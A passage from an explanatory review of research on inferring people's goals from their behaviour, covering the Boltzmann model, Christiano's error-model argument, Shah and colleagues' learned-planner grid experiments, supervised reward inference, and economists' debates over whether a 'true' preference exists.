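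The Boltzmann model is a much stronger normative assumption, and parts of it are unnecessary for some purposes. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who uses the model still finds the best actions if people take those actions more often than any others. This weaker assumption is plausible when people choose lunch, but it fails for the tourist in France who usually passes the branch on the wrong side.

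The impossibility result also covers every possible reward, while a practical method may need to consider only a few. The designer of a navigation system can assume that drivers want to arrive and do not want to crash. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) accepts that goal inference works in such narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks it can work for driving between two places but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

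### Why better prediction is not enough

Christiano made a similar point before the formal proof. In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano explains that machine learning researchers normally judge a model by its accuracy. But a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes, so it supports only imitation. To improve on the person, a system needs a model of errors to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard, which is why he calls the error model "the main affair".

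Steinhardt and Evans show how a model with the wrong goal can predict behaviour slightly better than one with the right goal. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person plans would make it less accurate than the first. They suggest, as one remedy, giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, but the observer then has to decide which ones those are.

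In one simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last. One model assumes that the person is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the work. When the person finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second model allows that the person may give too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to the person not caring. The second model does better because its designers included procrastination among its possible explanations.

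### Evidence from inside the demonstrator

Two people who behave the same way may reach their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

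If the player were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from the opponent's manner, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose. The observer would learn more than by watching the player, but would still need to know what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "probability of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

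Steinhardt and Evans illustrate a related difficulty with a video of a pilot hitting back at an attacker. The blow may be a reflex that reveals nothing about what he values. A brain recording might show whether he deliberated first, but an observer would still need to assume that deliberate actions reveal values and reflexes do not.

### Learning one planner from many tasks

The attempts to learn a planner all add information. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because the person could still be minimising the opposite reward in every task. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

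Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its structure resembles step-by-step calculation of long-run values. When some rewards are known, the first algorithm trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards on the other tasks until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.

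The second algorithm uses no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person. The network tends to stay close to its starting point during this adjustment, so the initial training builds in the assumption that the person is nearly optimal.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six simulated demonstrators chose without noise: an optimal one, two that discounted hyperbolically, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Six more used the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. The first algorithm received 7,000 tasks with known rewards and 1,000 with unknown rewards, while the second received 8,000 with unknown rewards. The table gives the share of the achievable true reward that an agent earned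 by optimising the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann agent | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no starting point | 3% | 3% |
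| Exact planning, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner gave the best average, but much of the advantage came from adapting to noise. Without noise, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could do well on these grids by finding the most valuable square and staying there, and most biased demonstrators revealed where that square was. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learned planner earned almost 99% of the achievable reward, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

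The last row shows the drawback of using a neural network as the planner. For demonstrators without noise, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model did better than an approximate one that could adapt. Shah and colleagues conclude that a compromise between learning everything and using known biases is needed until such networks improve.

The version with no starting point confirms Christiano's worry about accuracy. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions on new maps with the same rewards, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. Yet optimising the reward inferred with no starting point earned only 3% of what was achievable, so choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing a nearly useless reward.

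All these demonstrators were simulated, and each used one planner for every task, which people probably do not do. Someone may be patient about savings and impatient about lunch, and a planner learned from their savings choices would then lead us to infer the wrong reward from their lunch choices.

### Learning from behaviour labelled with rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* learns to predict reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. For each training task, it needs examples of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. The system then predicts a new person's reward from their behaviour in the same way.

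With unlimited data and a suitable network, the predicted reward provably converges to the average reward of everyone in the training population who behaves the same way. If three quarters of the workers who always have soup prefer it to curry by one point, and the rest prefer curry by one point, the system will predict that a new worker who always has soup prefers it by half a point. No method can do better on average from the same behaviour, but this prediction is wrong for every one of these workers.

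The system can infer a goal from behaviour that is not an attempt to achieve it. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target. The demonstrations were only gestures towards the target and never touched the object. On a scale where 0 is the initial distance from the target and 1 is the target itself, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations scored zero or less. The system could also infer the target when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the true target could be worked out from that place. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator.

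These results depend on a large amount of labelled data. The gesture test used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. For the same pick-up task with demonstrations that circled a wrong position, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.50 with only 80 tasks, and to 0.02 when each of those tasks also had only 100 labelled states. Where the labelled states did not cover the places an agent might explore, the inferred reward was sometimes high for the wrong behaviour.

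The labels contain the normative information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing from behaviour. In a simulation, the researchers write the rewards. They could assign goals to people, but people may make different mistakes when pursuing their own goals. The method also assumes that new people come from the same population as those in the training data. A system that learns from people who point at what they want will misread someone who points at what they want removed.

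### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists face a version of this problem in which the person always maximises expected reward but may be wrong about the odds, like the commuter who expects most connections to fail. Rawat and Rust explain that a policy contains far too few numbers to determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy's 30 independent numbers were too few to determine even the rewards, and the beliefs and discount factor add another 361 unknowns.

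One solution is to study people whose reward is known, as Reddy and colleagues did to learn false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can then infer from the direction of the serves how the players think each direction affects their chances. The information that separates goals from mistakes comes from the rules of tennis and the assumption that professionals want to win.

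More often, economists assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the probabilities from data and attribute everything else to preferences. The assumption is reasonable for people who face the same odds often and notice the results. In the commuter's case, it would lead economists to mistake the false belief for a dislike of changing trains.

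Inferring the discount factor also requires outside information. The review cites a result by Yao and colleagues that an observer can determine both the reward and the discount factors of experts who plan over different lengths of time. But the observer has to know that the experts share a reward and differ only in how far ahead they plan.

### Whether there is a true reward to find

So far, "the true reward" has meant the reward a researcher wrote into a simulation or one stipulated in an example. It is less clear what the phrase means for a real person whose choices conflict. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that this question is not well defined than to answer it.

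Many behavioural economists equate a person's welfare with what they would choose if they made no errors. Sunstein and Thaler, for example, describe poor decisions as ones that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. On this view, the true reward is the one the person would pursue if they made no errors, and the planner contains whatever keeps them from pursuing it.

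This view works well for the commuter. The belief about connections is false whatever the commuter wants, and someone could correct it and see what the commuter then chooses. The view can also explain why people sometimes regret a choice and why they are grateful for good advice.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that preference purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that economists have given no good reason to believe such an agent exists. Removing someone's errors of reasoning might not leave consistent preferences.

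Suppose a worker choosing between cake and fruit takes whichever the canteen displays first. The worker knows how both taste and what both do to the body, and makes no mistake in logic. The display affects which one looks appealing. Correcting every false belief would not change this pattern, so there may be no answer to which dessert the worker "really" prefers. An economist could say that the display should not matter, but that is a judgement about how people ought to choose.

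The objection is weaker when the mistake is about a fact, as it is for the commuter. Temptation is only partly a mistake of this kind. The person who sets out for the vegetarian café and stops for a doughnut has wrongly predicted their own later choices. Correcting that prediction would lead them to take the longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, but it would not show whether the strong preference for immediate rewards that makes the detour necessary is itself a mistake.

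Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid the question by keeping only the comparisons on which a person's choices agree. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If the canteen also offers a stale roll that the worker never takes, then cake and fruit both count as better than the roll, but neither counts as better than the other. An assistant can rule out the roll without deciding which display reveals the worker's true taste. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under mild conditions, these comparisons never form a cycle, so a finite menu contains at least one option that no other option is better than.

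The drawback is that the method may rank very few options. If someone plans to wait for $110 but takes $100 when the day comes, the method does not rank the two. Observing people in more circumstances can only remove rankings, because their new choices may conflict with earlier ones. In most statistical methods, by contrast, more data gives a more definite answer.

A consistent mistake also passes the test. If the commuter takes the direct train every day because of the false belief, the method ranks the direct train as better. If someone then corrects the belief and the commuter switches, the choices conflict and the method can't rank the two trains, although most people would trust the informed choice. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by letting the observer discard choices when there is separate evidence, such as from psychology or neuroscience, that the person misunderstood the options.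 The observer must then decide what counts as a misunderstanding, which is much harder for choices from a dessert display than for choices based on a railway timetable.
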